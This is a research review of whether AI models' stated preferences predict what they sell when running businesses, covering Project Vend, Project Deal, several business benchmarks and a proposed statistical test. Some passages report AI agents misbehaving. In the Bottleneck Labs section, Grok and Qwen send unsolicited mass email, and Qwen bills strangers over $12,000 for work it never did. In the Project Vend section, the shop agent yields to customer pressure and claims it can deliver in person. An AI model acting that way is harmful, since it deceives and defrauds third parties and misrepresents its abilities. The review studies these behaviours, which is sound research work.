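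Another 2026 experiment looked for such an effect where models had more room to improve. It began with standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, but a system prompt demanding the model's "absolute best effort" didn't raise the scores. The same kind of prompt did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese.

The authors first used forced choices to find out which outcomes each of seven models preferred. They then told each model that it was competing in a contest, and that a good entry would bring about an outcome from the top or bottom third of its own ranking. Three other language models judged each pair of texts, and the authors counted only unanimous verdicts. No model wrote reliably better on any of the four tasks when the outcome was one it preferred. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work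 than a prompt with nothing at stake.

The authors also measured 59 features of the texts, such as length and the use of rare words. When they told the models to try harder, 52 of the 59 features moved in the direction the judges favored. When the model preferred the outcome, 31 did, which is about what chance would produce. Harmful outcomes, such as funding for biological weapons, lowered the quality of the texts even after the authors removed refusals.

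They conclude that forced choices don't reveal desires that motivate a model, and that researchers should assume by default that it has no such desires. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that these preferences don't change how well a model writes. Developers train models to produce good work whatever it is for. A professional translator may also work equally well for clients she likes and clients she doesn't, and still prefer to take some over others.

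The donation and writing results are therefore compatible. In donation advice, the user asks for the model's ranking of the entities, so the ranking can directly affect the answer. In the writing contest, the ranking is irrelevant to what makes a good essay and could affect the result only by changing the model's effort. Slama and colleagues found the same difference within one study. A stated share may thus be a reasonable forecast of which product a model will recommend, but a model that usually names templates won't necessarily be worse at selling tutoring when told to.

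Another possible explanation for the writing result is that the models recognised a test and gave no weight to its promises. The authors doubt this because harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the texts, and because the models seldom expressed suspicion in their written reasoning and far more often took the scenario at face value. Neither point is decisive, since training can make a model react to the mention of biological weapons whether or not it treats them as real, and the main results came from runs with reasoning switched off, so there is no reasoning to inspect. Experiments with real money and customers avoid part of this problem.

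### When customers choose the stock

In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent's task, set in its system prompt, was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It could search the web, set prices and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, did the physical work.

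Customers soon influenced the stock more than the agent's own ideas did. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and a run of orders for what the agent called "specialty metal items" followed. Another suggested taking pre-orders for unusual goods, and the agent announced a "Custom Concierge" service. If a researcher had asked the same model in 100 fresh contexts what it would sell in an office, metal cubes would probably not have appeared. The agent stocked them because a customer's request had put them in its context.

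Customers also influenced the prices. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind.

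Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. If so, the model's steadiest preference in the shop was for pleasing whoever was writing to it, which doesn't favor any particular product. This was one shop with an old model and playful customers, but customers can make requests of agents elsewhere too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in company offices, where agents choose the stock and set the prices, and customers can ask for new items on Slack.

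The setting can also influence what an agent sells. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop run by an agent that uses Claude and started with $100,000. It stocks snacks, handmade candles and books, much like other shops in the neighborhood. The books include *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's work on the dangers of advanced AI, but one shop is a single sample, which is too little to show that this choice reflects what the agent cares about.

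The office shop is also the clearest case of a model slipping into a character. On April 1 the agent told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out it couldn't, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. An agent in that state might offer a service that only a human could provide, so a character can change what a model tries to sell as well as how it talks.

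### Selling on someone else's behalf

An agent that sells a person's belongings should act on that person's preferences. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's system prompt. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the version whose deals the employees honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

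The owners chose the goods, so a list of what these agents sold is almost no evidence of what Claude would choose to sell. The model did affect the prices, though. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, twice with Claude Opus 4.5 representing everyone and twice with a random mix of Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Among the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The median price was $12. In two of the runs, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer, for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

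Owners' instructions about bargaining style mattered less. Items whose owners wanted aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that difference came from the higher asking prices those owners had set. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

In one case an agent did choose for itself. An employee let her agent spend up to $5 on a gift for Claude, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. The seller had listed them as "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility", a phrase the agent repeated in its offer, so the description may have influenced the purchase as much as any taste for ping-pong balls. Repeating the purchase with a plainer description would help show how much the wording mattered. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, mentioned that it was moving into a new home. Anthropic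 suspects that Claude was playing a human on the internet, as the character reading would predict.

### When models choose the business

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, reported in December 2026, models came up with their own business ideas and tried to make a profit in the real world. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, ran five businesses apiece. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), an AI-written summary and so a weaker source, identifies two of the models as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It lists starting capital of $1,000 per business and a duration of 77 hours.

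| Developer | Business | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
| Anthropic | Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
| Anthropic | Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
| Anthropic | Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
| Anthropic | Tacky & Bright | 0 | $95 |
| OpenAI | Exhibit Volume | 0 | $18 |
| OpenAI | Shack Atlas | 0 | $30 |
| OpenAI | Nolan Drawing Office | 0 | $64 |
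| OpenAI | Jolly Take | 0 | $81 |
| OpenAI | Gathered Portrait | 0 | $254 |
| Google | ClearLoad | 1 | $265 |
| Google | Pine & Crew | 0 | $130 |
| Google | Hearthwish | 0 | $273 |
| Google | Giltpost | 0 | $303 |
| Google | DayRun Print | 0 | $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and ten of them sold nothing. A few of the names suggest a product and a buyer. Same Day Funeral Programs was presumably for bereaved families, and Translated by Tomorrow was presumably for people with an urgent document. Santa Picked Up was evidently a Christmas business, which suggests that the date influenced the choice. Most of the other names are too vague to classify, so a researcher would have to use each business's website and advertisements to label what it offered and to whom.

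A model can favor a product and still fail to sell it, so poor sales are not evidence against a preference. Losses are also a poor guide to preference, because a business that spends almost nothing loses almost nothing. OpenAI's model lost the least, an average of $89 per business, compared with $203 for Anthropic's and $256 for Google's, but according to SnipVote, OpenAI's model bought no advertising. Half of the total loss of Anthropic's model came from one business, the funeral programs.

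Four of the five Anthropic businesses made a sale, compared with none of OpenAI's. If the models were equally good at selling, a split this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, which is weak evidence when there are three pairs of models to compare. The Wilson intervals are also wide, at 38% to 96% for Anthropic's businesses and 0% to 43% for OpenAI's.

A sample of five businesses can still be enough to test a strong prediction about products. If a model really started a digital-product business 62% of the time, the chance that none of five businesses would sell digital products is 0.38⁵, or 0.8%. If the true share were 30%, the chance would be 17%, so five businesses of other kinds would be only weak evidence against it. Both figures assume that each business began in a fresh context. An agent that planned all five together would have a reason to make them different, as a model does when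 asked for a list.

An agent may also abandon its first idea when it meets an obstacle. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test in which seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them unsolicited email. Qwen 3.8 sent so much unsolicited email that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. A model asked what it would sell is unlikely to answer "invoices for work I haven't done." Qwen got to that point step by step after its earlier approach failed, and a single question in a fresh context can't reproduce that sequence.

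### Comparing what a model says with what it sells

None of these projects measured both what a model says it would sell and what it does when it runs a business. The studies of stated preference did not have models run businesses, and the business tests did not publish how often a model gave each answer in fresh contexts. To compare the two directly, a researcher would ask one model version what it would sell, in fresh contexts and under several wordings. Some prompts would describe the budget and tools that the agent will have. The researcher would then run the same version as an agent many times, each time with the same instructions, budget and tools and no memory of earlier runs.

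For every run, the researcher would record the first product the agent commits to, for instance by publishing an offer, and the product it is selling at the end. These should often differ if the repeated answer is only a typical answer, whereas an agent with a strong disposition should stick with its first product through some bad news. The researcher should also record the customers the agent pursues separately from those who pay, since most of Andon Labs' businesses had no paying customers. Labellers should use the same categories for answers and businesses, without knowing which they are labelling.

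Write s(x) for the share of answers that name product x and a(x) for the share of businesses that sell it. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

D = ½ Σ |s(x) − a(x)|.

Suppose that, of 100 businesses, 40% offer digital products, 10% services, 35% software and 10% other products, while 5% never offer anything. The differences from the stated shares in the invented example (62%, 21%, 9%, 3% and 5%) are 22, 11, 26, 7 and 0 points, so D is 0.33.

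Chance alone would make D larger than zero. Two sets of 100 draws from the stated distribution would differ by about 0.09 on average, and 100 answers would differ from 20 businesses by about 0.15. To test whether a D of 0.33 is too large to be due to chance, the researcher can pool all the labels and randomly divide them into two groups of the original sizes thousands of times. If almost none of these divisions gives a D of 0.33 or more, the model's businesses differ from its answers.

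A small distance wouldn't show why the results in the two settings match, because a disposition and a typical answer can each produce the same product in both. Changing the agents' circumstances would help separate these explanations. Some agents could get reliable figures showing that tutoring earns slightly more than templates. A model with a disposition towards templates should give up some profit to keep selling them. Others could get a different character in the system prompt, such as a retired carpenter, or run the business for a named owner with particular skills. If the product changes with the character or owner, the original share mostly reflected whatever seller the model had assumed. Agents in another group should each sell a randomly assigned product, since an agent may choose templates only because it makes them better than anything else.

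Money is the main obstacle to running such a test. Andon Labs' 15 businesses lost an average of $183 each, so 100 would lose about $18,000, before the cost of running the models. Bottleneck Labs spent around $450 per agent, mostly on running the models, or about $45,000 for 100. The businesses could also interfere with each other. If 62 agents offered budget templates in the same week, they would compete for the same customers and might change course, so their choices would no longer be independent. Spreading the starts over several months would reduce the interference, but the season and the model version could change between starts.

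Simulation makes repetition much cheaper. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has models run a vending machine for a simulated year and averages five runs per model. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. But the simulation fixes the type of business in advance, and a model may notice that its customers aren't real. A cheaper compromise is to give agents real tools and real market information but end each run when the agent first tries to publish an offer or spend money. This would measure the choice of product and intended buyer in realistic conditions, without sending spam to strangers. It couldn't show whether the agent would stay with its choice after a week without a sale.
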